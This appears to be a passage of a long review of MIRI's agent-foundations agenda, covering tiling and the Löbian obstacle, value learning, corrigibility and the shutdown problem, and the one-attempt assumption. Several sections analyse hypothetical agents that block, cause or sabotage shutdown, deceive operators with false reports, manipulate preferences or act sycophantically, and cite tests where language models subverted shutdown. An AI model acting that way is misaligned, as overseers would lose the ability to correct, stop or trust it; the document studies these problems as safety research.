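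The Löbian obstacle is that an agent that accepts a modification only with a proof of its safety cannot approve even an exact copy of itself. It has the same difficulty when it relies on its own later decisions, even if it builds nothing. This is easy to confuse with the familiar point that some safe programs cannot be proved safe. In an online exchange, *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one participant proposed that an agent should require such proofs. He conceded that this would rule out some safe modifications but did not think the restriction mattered much. The reply was that requiring proofs was the "obvious" strategy from which MIRI had started, and that MIRI's work on the Löbian obstacle did not concern those lost modifications.

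Mathematicians have proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed, so the obstacle does not depend on assuming unlimited computing power.

### A chain of weaker theories

An agent cannot prove that its own theory is sound (that everything the theory proves is true), but it can prove this about a weaker theory. Suppose T₀ is Peano arithmetic, and T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves X, then X" for every statement X. These axioms are safe to add because they refer to T₀, not to T₁. The same step can be repeated as many times as needed.

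| Theory | Contents | Proof-using successors it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| T₀ | Peano arithmetic | None that use T₀ |
| T₁ | T₀, plus "if T₀ proves X, then X" for every X | Those that use T₀ |
| T₂ | T₁, plus "if T₁ proves X, then X" for every X | Those that use T₁ or T₀ |
| T₁₀₀ | T₉₉, plus "if T₉₉ proves X, then X" for every X | Those that use T₉₉ or anything lower |

An agent using T₁₀₀ can build a successor that uses T₉₉, which can build one that uses T₉₈, and so on. The hundredth successor uses T₀ and cannot approve another like itself. The designers could start at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, but they would still be choosing how many improvements the system could ever make. An agent whose theory includes all the numbered ones could approve a successor using any of them, but that successor would have to use a particular one, which would again limit how many could follow.

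The workaround also makes each successor reason in a weaker theory than its parent, so the successor can never prove some things its parent could, even if it has better hardware and faster algorithms.

A different failure arises when every agent trusts the next one without end. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, on any day it likes. Each day it can press the button or leave the job to the next day's version of itself. It trusts that version to act only on sound proofs that somebody will press the button, so it can prove that leaving the job is fine. The next day's version reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. MIRI's researchers called this the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares presented it and the Löbian obstacle at a conference in 2014 as two ways simple designs for a self-improving agent go wrong.

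### Solutions that work for some goals

Fallenstein proposed a way to keep the same theory in every generation, later known as parametric polymorphism. In a simple version, the theory contains a symbol *k* for a whole number whose value the theory doesn't fix. The agent's goal is for nothing to go wrong during the next *k* steps. Under one additional rule, if *k* is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about *k*, then the statement is true of *k* − 1.

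The agent can now approve a successor with the same goal and the same theory. It checks directly that building the successor is harmless. The successor will act only on a proof that nothing will go wrong for *k* steps after it starts. From the additional rule, the agent concludes that nothing will go wrong for *k* − 1 of those steps. Adding the building step makes *k* steps, which is what the agent had to prove. If *k* is 0, there are no steps to check.

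Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the agent infers a slightly weaker statement than the one its successor has proved, with *k* − 1 in place of *k*. The countdown still happens, but the theory never specifies the number it applies to, so the chain has no last member. The theory is sound whichever whole number *k* stands for, so somebody outside the system can see that nothing will go wrong for any number of steps, although the agent itself cannot prove this.

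The method works better for goals of avoiding harm than for getting something done. An agent that must press a button within *k* steps cannot rule out that *k* is 0, so it has to press the button immediately. This avoids the procrastination paradox, but it also prevents the agent from leaving the job to a successor that would do it better.

According to *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014), Fallenstein and Soares had proved that some agents that act on proofs can "tile" if they can prove certain convenient properties of their environment. Tiling means approving successors like themselves without running into Gödel's problem. Soares then showed that causal graphs, Pearl's diagrams of causes and effects, provide such an environment if they have a specific structure, and he simplified the conditions. A robot in an unfamiliar city could hardly prove that its surroundings meet these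 conditions.

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented the idea in working software in 2015. Their program runs in HOL4, a computer tool for checking mathematical proofs. It lets a user move from "this statement is provable" to the statement itself, which is the step the agent with the tank could not take. To do this, they had to assume the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so large that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove it exists. To support a chain of successors, they needed an infinite hierarchy of these assumptions.

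An internal reviewer for Open Philanthropy did not count the method for chains of successors as a contribution of the 2015 paper, because Fallenstein had proposed it earlier. MIRI answered that it had chosen the paper for review mainly because of Kumar's work on the theorem prover. The result shows that a computer can carry out this kind of reasoning, but the user still needs a stronger theory to justify trust in a weaker one.

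### Whether the obstacle exists only in logic

In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein consider the objection that these difficulties may come only from using formal logic, since real agents will have to use logical uncertainty to reason about smarter successors. They reply that many of the obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics "in a straightforward way". They cite 2014 work by Fallenstein, which found that the procrastination paradox can arise in probabilistic logic too.

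*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) is more optimistic about the central difficulty. The paper credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This is compatible with the agenda's reply, because an agent can escape Löb's theorem and still procrastinate. But it does mean that the Löbian obstacle arises only when an agent reasons with complete certainty. Logical induction also supports this optimism, since a logical inductor expects its future beliefs to be better than its present ones.

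Armstrong removed an obstacle but, Demski and colleagues write, did not offer a positive result. They tried to supply one for agents that maximise expected utility. In their terms, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify it, given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join this research, presents tiling as a test of any proposed agent design. If an agent with that design would choose to turn itself into something else, something is wrong with the design. According to the same post, this test rules out most existing decision theories.

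Demski and colleagues illustrate the point with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An agent that has seen heads and updates on it will refuse, because paying would now only lose it $10. If it could modify itself before the toss, it would make itself pay, so its way of deciding does not tile. An updateless agent pays without modifying itself.

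Their simplest theorem is about an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. The proof takes three steps:

1. Take any policy that includes rewriting oneself. There is another policy with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting. For example, where one robot alters its circuits with a soldering iron, the other only pretends to, and then acts as the altered robot would have acted.
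2. Assume that the world is "fair", in the sense that results depend only on outward behaviour.
3. The two policies are then equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes one enormous decision at the start, which leaves no later agent for it to trust, and no powerful agent could plan that way. The Vingean principle requires an agent that leaves some decisions for later and does not know how they will turn out.

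An earlier version of updateless decision theory is closer to this, because an agent using it chooses a response to each observation separately. But such an agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose somebody asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. It receives $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability *r* to choosing red in the other round, then red is worth 5*r* and green is worth 10(1 − *r*). It prefers red whenever *r* is above two-thirds, although choosing green twice would earn twice as much as choosing red twice, so it would have a reason to rewrite itself.

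To prove that it tiles, Demski and colleagues first had to assume that it never faces such traps. They say the resulting trust rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent's own decisions are good. They then tried narrower assumptions, such as that each modification changes the response to only one observation. They present all their results as mathematical sketches.

The fairness assumption is also stronger than it may seem. It rules out punishing an agent for the programming language it is written in or for the details of how it thinks. But people who oversee AI systems may have good reasons to care how a system thinks. If developers gave more freedom to systems whose reasoning they could inspect, a system would have a reason to change how it reasons, and the theorems would not apply to it.

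Demski and colleagues say tiling theorems are still far from yielding significant practical advice. Ten years after the agenda, this line of work had moved away from formal proof but still used highly simplified agents.

### Systems that improve without proofs

A more serious objection is that nobody improves real AI systems by proving theorems about their successors. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Opus 4.8 by trial and error, without a proof that the result was safe.

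The Open Philanthropy reviewer described MIRI as believing that the best approaches to robust reasoning would resemble logical reasoning, so that obstacles to proof would also hinder practical reasoners. MIRI replied that this did not "quite capture" its view. Still, starting from formal logic makes sense only if something learned there carries over to practical reasoners, and work since then has given this modest support at best. Löb's theorem, which took up most of the early effort, turned out not to constrain probabilistic reasoners, but the puzzles about coordination and procrastination did carry over in some form.

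The derivation also requires the agent to read its successor's code and prove which rule the successor follows, before Löb's theorem causes any trouble. Current systems do not allow this. Deep Blue's programmers could describe its rule because they had written it, but a trained neural network has no such written rule, so someone evaluating one cannot get past the first step to reach the fourth.

The Vingean principle applies to Sonnet 5 and Anthropic's researchers as much as to an agent using Peano arithmetic, because it does not depend on proofs. Neither Sonnet 5 nor the researchers could list what Opus 4.8 would do in every conversation, so they relied on samples. If a system behaves well in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in a million cases would therefore take about three million trials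 without a failure. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion, and at one in a billion, a series of a billion rewrites would still probably go wrong. The calculation also assumes that the trials are drawn from the same situations the system will meet in use, and a more capable successor may be able to tell testing from use.

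## Value specification and tolerance of error

An agent could reason reliably about logic, its own decisions and its successors and still do great harm if it had the wrong goal. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a superintelligent system whose task is to cure cancer. It might steal resources, build so many robotic laboratories that it damages the biosphere, and kidnap people to experiment on. Its makers presumably wanted a cure "without doing anything bad", but what counts as bad depends on a lot of shared knowledge that people never write down. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015) words the goal more carefully, as finding a process that removes cancerous cells from a person's body without harming that person, but all three plans are still compatible with that wording.

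Soares and Fallenstein accept that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, but they do not think that understanding a goal leads an agent to adopt it. People know that natural selection made sex pleasant because it leads to reproduction, yet they do not conclude that contraception is wrong. In the same way, a system could work out exactly what its makers intended and still pursue the goal they actually gave it.

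Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, traces the point to David Hume, who noticed in 1739 that philosophers slide from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be. If a mind prefers a future full of happy and varied civilisations to one full of paperclips, a comparison somewhere in its workings ranks the civilisations higher. A programmer could reverse that comparison without changing what the mind knows, so knowledge alone cannot settle which goal a mind has. The argument shows that two minds can have the same knowledge and different goals, but not how often this would happen in systems that learn both from the same data.

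### Goals that leave something out

In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent system to produce as much of what the first system recognises as happiness as possible. Soares expects the intelligent system to build vast numbers of cheap animatronics, moving puppets that look happy enough for the first system to count them. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

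Hibbard's goal rewards only the number of happy-looking figures and ignores their size and moral worth. Suppose the system can use 70 kilograms of material either to support one adult or to make 10,000 puppets weighing 7 grams each. The puppets score 10,000 times as high. Almost everything that looks happy in ordinary conditions is a person, so the count is normally a good guide to what people care about, but nothing in the goal limits the system to ordinary conditions. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that a system that optimises only some of the relevant variables will often set the others to extreme values.

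Soares argues that adding conditions would not solve the problem, because the system would still be maximising the count and would take the nearest route the rules left open. If programmers required real people, the system might drug them, and if programmers also banned drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. Soares also relies on Yudkowsky's thesis that human values are complex and fragile, so leaving out one thing, such as respect for freedom, could destroy nearly all the value of an outcome. He does not defend this thesis, and his case against writing goals by hand is only as strong as the thesis.

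### Learning goals from examples

If nobody can write the goal down, a system might learn it from examples, as a classifier learns to recognise cats. In Soares's simplified picture, the system builds a model of the world, predicts the outcomes of its possible actions, and takes the action whose outcome it rates highest. People label example outcomes as good or bad, and the system adjusts its ratings to fit the labels.

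It is not obvious what people should label. If they label parts of the system's model of the world, they run into the ontology identification problem when the model changes. Soares adds that if a diamond-making system no longer found carbon atoms in its model, it would be indifferent between all the futures it considered likely, so its actions would depend on the tiny chance that carbon atoms were fundamental after all. If people label the system's observations instead, the system has to work out which things in the world the labels refer to.

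Training examples can also fit more than one rule. Soares retells a parable, whose details vary between tellings, about a classifier that learned to detect tanks hidden in woods. It did very well even on pictures held back from training, but badly on new ones. All the pictures with tanks came from a cloudy day and all the others from a sunny day, so the classifier had learned to recognise dull light. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues add a case that Tom Dietterich recalled from his own laboratory. A classifier seemed to be very good at telling types of bug apart on microscope slides, but it was using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which depended on the day each slide was made.

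Value learning has the same weakness. Suppose people label scenes of happy people as good and scenes of pointless suffering as bad. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things that look happy are good, and a system that learned this rule would build happy-looking puppets. The people labelling the scenes could easily forget to include such a puppet and label it worthless. Soares adds that people who leave something out of the training examples will probably leave it out of the tests as well. This supports the agenda's distrust of testing better than the evolved radio does, because Layzell knew to check his circuits with an oscilloscope.

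Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system that notices when its training examples are ambiguous and asks its operators to resolve the ambiguity. Machine learning researchers already had such programs, called active learners. An active learner keeps every rule that fits the examples so far. In the story of the tanks, it would keep both "there is a tank" and "the light is dull". It would look for a picture for which the two rules give different answers, such as a tank in sunshine, and ask a person to label it. If the person answered "tank", it would drop the rule about the light.

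A system that is learning human values would have far more rules to choose between. Soares imagines one that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about hills, and asks whether happy people need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. Taylor and colleagues add that the guarantees for active learners usually require either a very simple set of possible rules or new cases of the same kind as the training examples. A guarantee that relies on the second condition no longer holds if an army hears about the classifier and disguises its tanks.

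### Working out what the operators want

A system with a good model of people could tell, without asking, whether they care more about brains than about breezes. Soares and Fallenstein therefore suggest that the system could model its operators, extract their preferences from the model and act on them. They consider inverse reinforcement learning a good start. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain somebody's behaviour. According to *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), such methods assume that people act effectively to get what they want. A method that makes this assumption would infer that someone who lost a chess game by mistake wanted to lose.

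Soares also objects that the existing methods define the reward by what a person observes. Suppose an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and use what it saved to improve the operator's life. In both cases it reports that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may prefer what he sees in the second case, though he would be horrified if he knew the truth.

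A system that acts on its operators' preferences could also satisfy those preferences by changing the operators so that they are easier to satisfy. Programmers can't just forbid it to influence them, because every question it asks them has some influence. The problem is harder if the operators don't know what they want and ask for whatever they would choose with more time to think. A superintelligent search for persuasive moral arguments might find invalid ones that persuade everybody, including the operators, who then could not reliably tell them from valid ones.

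### Why the agenda spent less time on values

Value learning is the part of the agenda closest to machine learning. Soares writes that it could make success possible, while all other precautions exist to prevent disaster. Yudkowsky calls the choice of a superintelligence's goals the most important issue in the subject. But Soares and Fallenstein found fewer questions in value learning that people could work on at the time. Soares thought modelling the operator was critical in the long run but hard to work on immediately. Yudkowsky adds that the algorithms of 2015 were not smart enough to show most of the difficulties he expected, so nobody could test solutions to them.

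This is a good reason for postponing work on modelling operators, but a weaker one for postponing work on ambiguity. Active learning was an established field in 2014, with theorems and working programs, while nobody knew what a correct theory of logical counterfactuals would look like. By the agenda's criterion of tractability, ambiguity identification should have ranked at least as high as decision theory. It may have ranked lower on being uncrowded, since anyone building a classifier has reason to want it to recognise unfamiliar cases.

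### Agents that accept correction

Soares and Fallenstein assumed that the first version of an advanced system would contain mistakes, so they wanted people to be able to keep correcting it. This is in some tension with the idea that the system has to be right at launch. They expected the system to resist correction by default. For example, if programmers change a diamond-making agent's goal to making graphite, it will make less diamond, so it has a reason to stop them, even if it knows that they wanted graphite all along.

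*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that meets at least four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It makes sure people can still correct it after it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

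MIRI's 2014 research agenda rejects penalising deception as a solution, because the agent would still gain by misleading its programmers and would look for ways to do so that the definition of deception did not cover. It instead favours building a system that never searches for such ways, even if the search would probably fail.

MIRI's researchers are also sceptical of making the agent uncertain about its goal. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them. It would accept evidence about whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it would resist people who wanted to turn it off to stop it drugging them, because they object to the instruction itself, which it does not doubt.

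### The shutdown problem in numbers

To study corrigibility in a small model, Soares and colleagues imagined an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It has a normal goal for when nobody presses the button and a shutdown goal for when somebody does. Soares and colleagues wanted to combine these into a single utility function with five properties:

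1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard. Suppose the normal goal is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth 3, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 3 = 6.5. If it can block the button and loses 1 by blocking it, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it does.

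Making shutdown more attractive can cause the opposite problem. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent expects 15 from leaving the button alone and 19 from giving up 1 to make sure somebody presses it. An agent that could not reach the button might do something harmful on purpose so that its programmers would press it.

Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference adds a compensating payment to the value of shutdown. The payment is a number in the utility function, not money:

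payment = expected value of the normal goal if nobody presses − expected value of shutdown if somebody does

Here the compensation is 10 − 3 = 7, which makes shutting down worth 10, the same as carrying on. The agent now expects 10 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it blocks it, so it no longer has a motive to interfere. It still shuts down when somebody presses the button, because it receives the 7 whatever it does next and shutting down is the best of its remaining options. The compensation has to change with the agent's prospects. If the normal goal becomes worth 50, the compensation must rise to 47, or the agent will want to block the button again.

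Arbital's article *Utility indifference* describes this switch between two goals as the most basic form of value learning, because the agent changes what it pursues in response to an observation.

However, the compensation also makes up for damage to the shutdown system. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. It takes slightly more work to write software that stops the machines safely when somebody presses the button.

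| | Normal goal, if nobody presses | Shutdown, if somebody presses | Payment | Value to the agent either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that obeys the button | 9.9 | 3 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| Software that ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button, although this would be disastrous in a shutdown. Soares and colleagues prove that it will do so however small the gain and however bad the result. The added utility of 7 removed the agent's motive to block the button but gave it no motive to keep the button working. They thought this would be hard to fix, because an agent that follows its normal goal exactly until somebody presses the button will not use any resources to prepare for shutdown.

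The extra utility for shutting down also gives the agent a reason to "manage the news" by having the shutdown button pressed when things go badly. In an example from the paper, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent can instead build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when the normal goal yields 10. The extra utility raises the value of shutdown to 10 as well, so the agent gets 10 either way and builds the arm.

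An evidential reasoner makes a similar mistake when it pays a blackmailer because paying is a sign of good news. Soares and colleagues therefore suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve this part of the problem. Their suggestion links decision theory to safety more directly than the agenda itself does.

They also had no definition of shutting down. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it let go of the machinery at once, but if it first dismantled everything, parts of it would have to keep running for days. They concluded that no known proposal had all five properties, and that a solution might require giving up utility maximisation altogether.

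### Later work on learning values

Researchers outside MIRI took up both lines of work. According to Taylor and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) discusses a problem very similar to ambiguity identification under the name "robustness to distributional change". The Future of Life Institute's map of safety research borrows heavily from the agenda and includes utility indifference and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In the latter, a person and a machine work together towards the person's goals, which only the person knows at first.

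This approach suggests a different answer to the shutdown problem. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes Russell's claim that machines uncertain about their objectives "will allow themselves to be switched off". Suppose a machine has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20 to its operator, and the operator knows which. The expected value is −5 if the machine goes ahead and 0 if it switches itself off. If it lets the operator decide, the operator will allow the plan only when it is worth 10, so the expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The machine therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

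The objection Soares and colleagues raised in 2015 still applies. The machine defers because it thinks the operator knows something it doesn't. If a flaw in how it learns about people makes it certain that the plan is worth 10, it has nothing to gain by letting the operator decide, and it may lose if the operator switches it off.

Developers of language models adopted a simpler form of value learning. People rate a model's behaviour, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. Because people rate only behaviour, developers could use this method without solving ontology identification, so it was as much a rival to the agenda as a development of it. Ambiguity remained, because high ratings can fit both "tell people the truth" and "tell people what they want to hear". A model that learns the second rule is sycophantic. Chen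 and colleagues' automated researchers tried to repair ten faults and reduced sycophancy the least.

Some researchers stayed closer to the original aim. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI to maximise. Stuart Armstrong later proposed a way to combine a person's preferences into a utility function. According to the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, the AI would do most of the inferring, and people would supply the right assumptions and definitions.

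*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* proposes that machines infer people's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. If a system knew why somebody wanted people to be happy, it might conclude that puppets would not satisfy that wish, even if nobody had shown it a puppet.

### Later work on shutdown

One early extension dealt with systems that learn by trial and error. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Armstrong pointed out that a learner whose operators keep interrupting it may learn to disable the red button they use to stop it.

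Elliott Thornley (2024) then proved three theorems about agents that can leave a shutdown button alone or change the chance that somebody presses it. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the first theorem covers an agent that prefers some prospect in which nobody presses the button to some prospect in which somebody does. Under Thornley's conditions, this agent will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one.

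The agent that values its goal at 10 and shutdown at 3 has this kind of preference. Many decision theorists would find Thornley's conditions modest. One, for example, is that an agent plans by reasoning backwards from the end. The theorems therefore show designers which assumptions they would have to consider giving up.

*The Law of Stop* describes two proposals for avoiding the problem. In December 2025 Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon proposed lexicographic preferences, in which the most important consideration decides and the others only break ties, so no amount of a lesser good can outweigh it. This works only if the agent's surroundings can cope with the move to a safe state, which the building site example shows is a significant condition.

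Vincent Conitzer proposed an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. It does useful work as a secondary goal while it is too weak to achieve the main one, and shuts itself down if it becomes able to defeat its containment. This design drops the requirement that an agent should not want to cause its own shutdown. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) defends the same general idea against the objection that such an agent would manipulate people into switching it off. The objection seems most serious for an agent that can do harm but cannot reach its own switch.

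Other researchers doubt that agents will usually resist shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues had argued in 2021 that avoiding shutdown is the better choice for most possible goals. Suppose an agent's future can end in four ways, only one of which involves shutdown. If we assign four different values to these endings in every possible order, the best ending requires staying on in three-quarters of the orders. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values tells us little about how that agent will behave. Developers do not pick goals at random, so this is a fair objection to any estimate of how common resistance will be, but it doesn't affect the calculation for an agent that does value its goal above shutdown.

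According to *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), researchers found that some leading language models occasionally subverted a shutdown mechanism in simple test environments when they had not finished a task. This suggests that shutdown resistance is not only theoretical, although these tests don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

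## How far the case rested on one self-improving system that had to be right before launch

Resistance to shutdown does the most harm in a system too capable for anyone to stop. A reader of the 2014 agenda could easily conclude that MIRI was planning only for that case, in which the first superintelligent system is a single self-improving one that must be acceptable at launch because nobody can fix it afterwards. If the agenda depends on this one-attempt assumption, anyone who expects AI to develop gradually, with many systems and many corrections, has little reason to accept MIRI's choice of problems.

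Neither version of the agenda contains the whole assumption in one place. The assumption combines six claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others. In this table, "stated" means that Soares and Fallenstein assert the claim, even with a hedge, and "implied" means that another part of their argument depends on it.

| Claim | Grade | Basis in the text |
|---|---|---|
| People build an initial system that then creates or becomes a superintelligence | Stated as likely | "seems likely" |
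| If so, the outcome depends entirely on the initial system's reasoning | Stated without a hedge | "depends entirely" |
| AI systems improve AI systems in an accelerating loop | Stated as a possibility | Good's observation that this "might" happen |
| One project gets decisively ahead of the rest | Absent, with hints | Warnings about power in few hands |
| Nobody can correct the system after launch | Implied as a danger | "only dubious control" |
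| The step from human level to superintelligence is fast | Absent | No estimate anywhere |

### What the word "entirely" would require

The claim about an initial system appears in the agenda's pages on Vingean reflection (reasoning about a more capable successor). Soares and Fallenstein hedge it twice, writing that it "seems likely" that people "may" not specify a superintelligence directly. The initial system can also build the superintelligence "anew" instead of rewriting its own code. A company whose model designs the next model fits this description just as well as a program that edits itself does.

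The resulting claim, made without qualification, is that if a system becomes superintelligent by modifying itself, its impact "depends entirely upon the correctness of the original agent's reasoning" about the modifications. This is literally true only if people cannot correct the modified versions, no other system is strong enough to restrain them, and they do not repair the mistakes they inherit.

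Suppose a system produces ten successors in a row, and each step has a 5% chance of permanently corrupting the goal. The probability that the goal survives all ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If people inspect every successor and repair four out of five corrupted ones, the chance of a lasting mistake falls to 1% per step, and the probability that the goal survives rises to about 90%. The outcome then depends on the inspectors as well as on the initial system.

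On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky gave a reason for expecting inherited mistakes to last. He and Muehlhauser were discussing strategy with three people from outside MIRI: Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

According to MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky thought that a system with wrong beliefs would make wrong predictions, so its healthy parts could detect the error. But if an error changes a tenth of the system's utility function, no observation will show that the changed part is wrong. A successor might correct its parent's mistakes about physics but keep the parent's corrupted goal. The word "entirely" is therefore more plausible for mistakes about goals than for mistakes in reasoning, which a more intelligent successor could find.

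Soares and Fallenstein also used "entirely" about goals in the original agenda, where they wrote that the benefit of a reliable system "still depends entirely upon whether it is given appropriate goals". An outcome cannot depend entirely on the goals and also entirely on the reasoning about modifications, so each sentence makes more sense as a claim that the factor is necessary. In the revised version, they dropped "entirely" from the sentence about goals but kept it in the sentence about self-modification.

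### An explosion without a timetable

The agenda gives little support for the claim about an intelligence explosion. Soares and Fallenstein cite Good's 1965 suggestion and add, from Bostrom, that an explosion is especially likely if the system can acquire more hardware, improve its software or design new hardware. They do not estimate how much each improvement would contribute to the next, which determines whether self-improvement leads to an explosion.

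In a simple model, an improvement of one unit lets a system find *k* further units, which let it find *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the total is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

If each improvement leads to another *k* times as large, a *k* of 0.5 eventually doubles the original improvement, and a *k* of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. The total grows without limit only when *k* is 1 or more. In its announcement of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 93-page report by Yudkowsky, MIRI acknowledged that very few people had tried to treat Good's thesis formally.

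Even a loop that grows without limit need not be fast, because each round could take a day or ten years. The only timing Soares and Fallenstein discuss is how long until smarter-than-human systems arrive. They allow for anything from ten years to a hundred, and the revised version supposes that such systems are probably decades away. Soares wrote in July 2015 that MIRI did not make strong claims about "exactly how quickly" AI systems would go from human level to superintelligence. He may have privately expected a fast transition, but he did not offer speed as a premise.

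In the original agenda, Soares and Fallenstein also expect several projects. One of their reasons for preferring research specific to alignment is that "teams" might otherwise have incentives to cut corners. A single team with no rivals would have less reason to hurry. Soares later described the wider problem as one of global coordination. But he and Fallenstein also warn that giving operators total control of a superintelligence would put unprecedented power "into the hands of a small few", and they imagine a system that keeps its programmers happy until it can gain "a decisive advantage". Both warnings assume that one system could come to dominate the rest, but neither requires only one project at the start.

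### Mistakes the designers expected to make

The claim that nobody could correct a system after launch is harder to judge, because the agenda contains evidence for and against it. Soares and Fallenstein write that a superintelligent system could acquire new hardware, alter its software and create other agents, and that its programmers might then have only "dubious control" over it. They are warning about what happens if designers take no precautions.

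They also write that mistakes in the initial version are "inevitable". They make cooperation with correction one of their three challenges, and they want agents that reason as if they were "potentially flawed in dangerous ways". None of this would make sense if they expected to launch a flawless system or thought correction was impossible whatever anyone did.

MIRI's researchers considered other ways to limit the damage from mistakes. One was reliable containment. Another, which they called domesticity, was to give a system a reason to have little effect on the world. This is hard because a computer's memory is a physical object, so a system that must not affect the physical world could not even store a number. Designers could allow it to use only its own hardware, but then they would have to rule out uses such as turning the motherboard into a radio. Whatever the system reports will also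 influence its programmers, who influence everything else in ways nobody can foresee.

The agenda's plan to delegate later research to early smarter-than-human systems is further evidence that its case did not rest on a single launch. The plan has at least two stages, and people can learn from the first before they finish the second.

But a very capable system still has to accept correction from the start, because people cannot count on a second chance to make it do so. If it does accept correction, a wrong goal is much less dangerous, because people can fix it. Suppose a new system has a 30% chance of having a seriously wrong goal and a 5% chance of resisting correction. If the two faults are independent, the chance of both is 1.5%. But if they have a common cause, such as a flaw in how the system learns from people, the chance of both could be close to 5%.

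This also explains how Soares could decline to predict how fast AI would develop and still ask for unusually high confidence in a superintelligent system before "online testing" begins. In that essay he wants people to be able to inspect and analyse such systems before deploying them. The demand applies to a system that might already be able to prevent correction, however long it took to build. So the agenda depends on a weaker version of the one-attempt assumption, in which a system must be correctable at launch but need not be perfect.

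### How the revised version differs

Most of the changes between the two versions move the text away from a single decisive launch.

| Passage | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Where mistakes are inevitable | "the initial version" | "early AI systems" |
| Intelligence explosion | In the main text, twice | In a footnote |
| What people may understand too early | Enough "to spark an intelligence explosion" | Enough to design generally intelligent systems |
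| Competing teams | May cut corners or take risks | No mention |
| What must come first in safety-critical work | "the theory" | "certain theoretical insights" |
| Future systems' influence | "great ability to control the future" | "dominant ability to determine the future" |
| Impact of a self-improving system | "depends entirely" on the original agent's reasoning | The same |

The change from "the initial version" to "early AI systems" matters most for the assumption that people get only one attempt. An initial version could be the only one people ever get to launch, but if there are several early systems, people can learn from one before they build the next. Moving the intelligence explosion to a footnote matters less than it might seem, because the main text's argument now rests on AI systems that rival people at scientific reasoning and planning, which could take over research without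 any explosion.

Some changes go the other way. The old version described systems "intended" to have a "great" ability to control the future, while the new one describes systems that "will have" a "dominant" ability to determine it. In both versions, the argument about research topics ends with a request that "theoretical understanding comes first" where the stakes are so high. The revised agenda therefore relies less on an intelligence explosion and on one initial system, but as much as before on the danger of superintelligence.

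### Earlier and stronger statements

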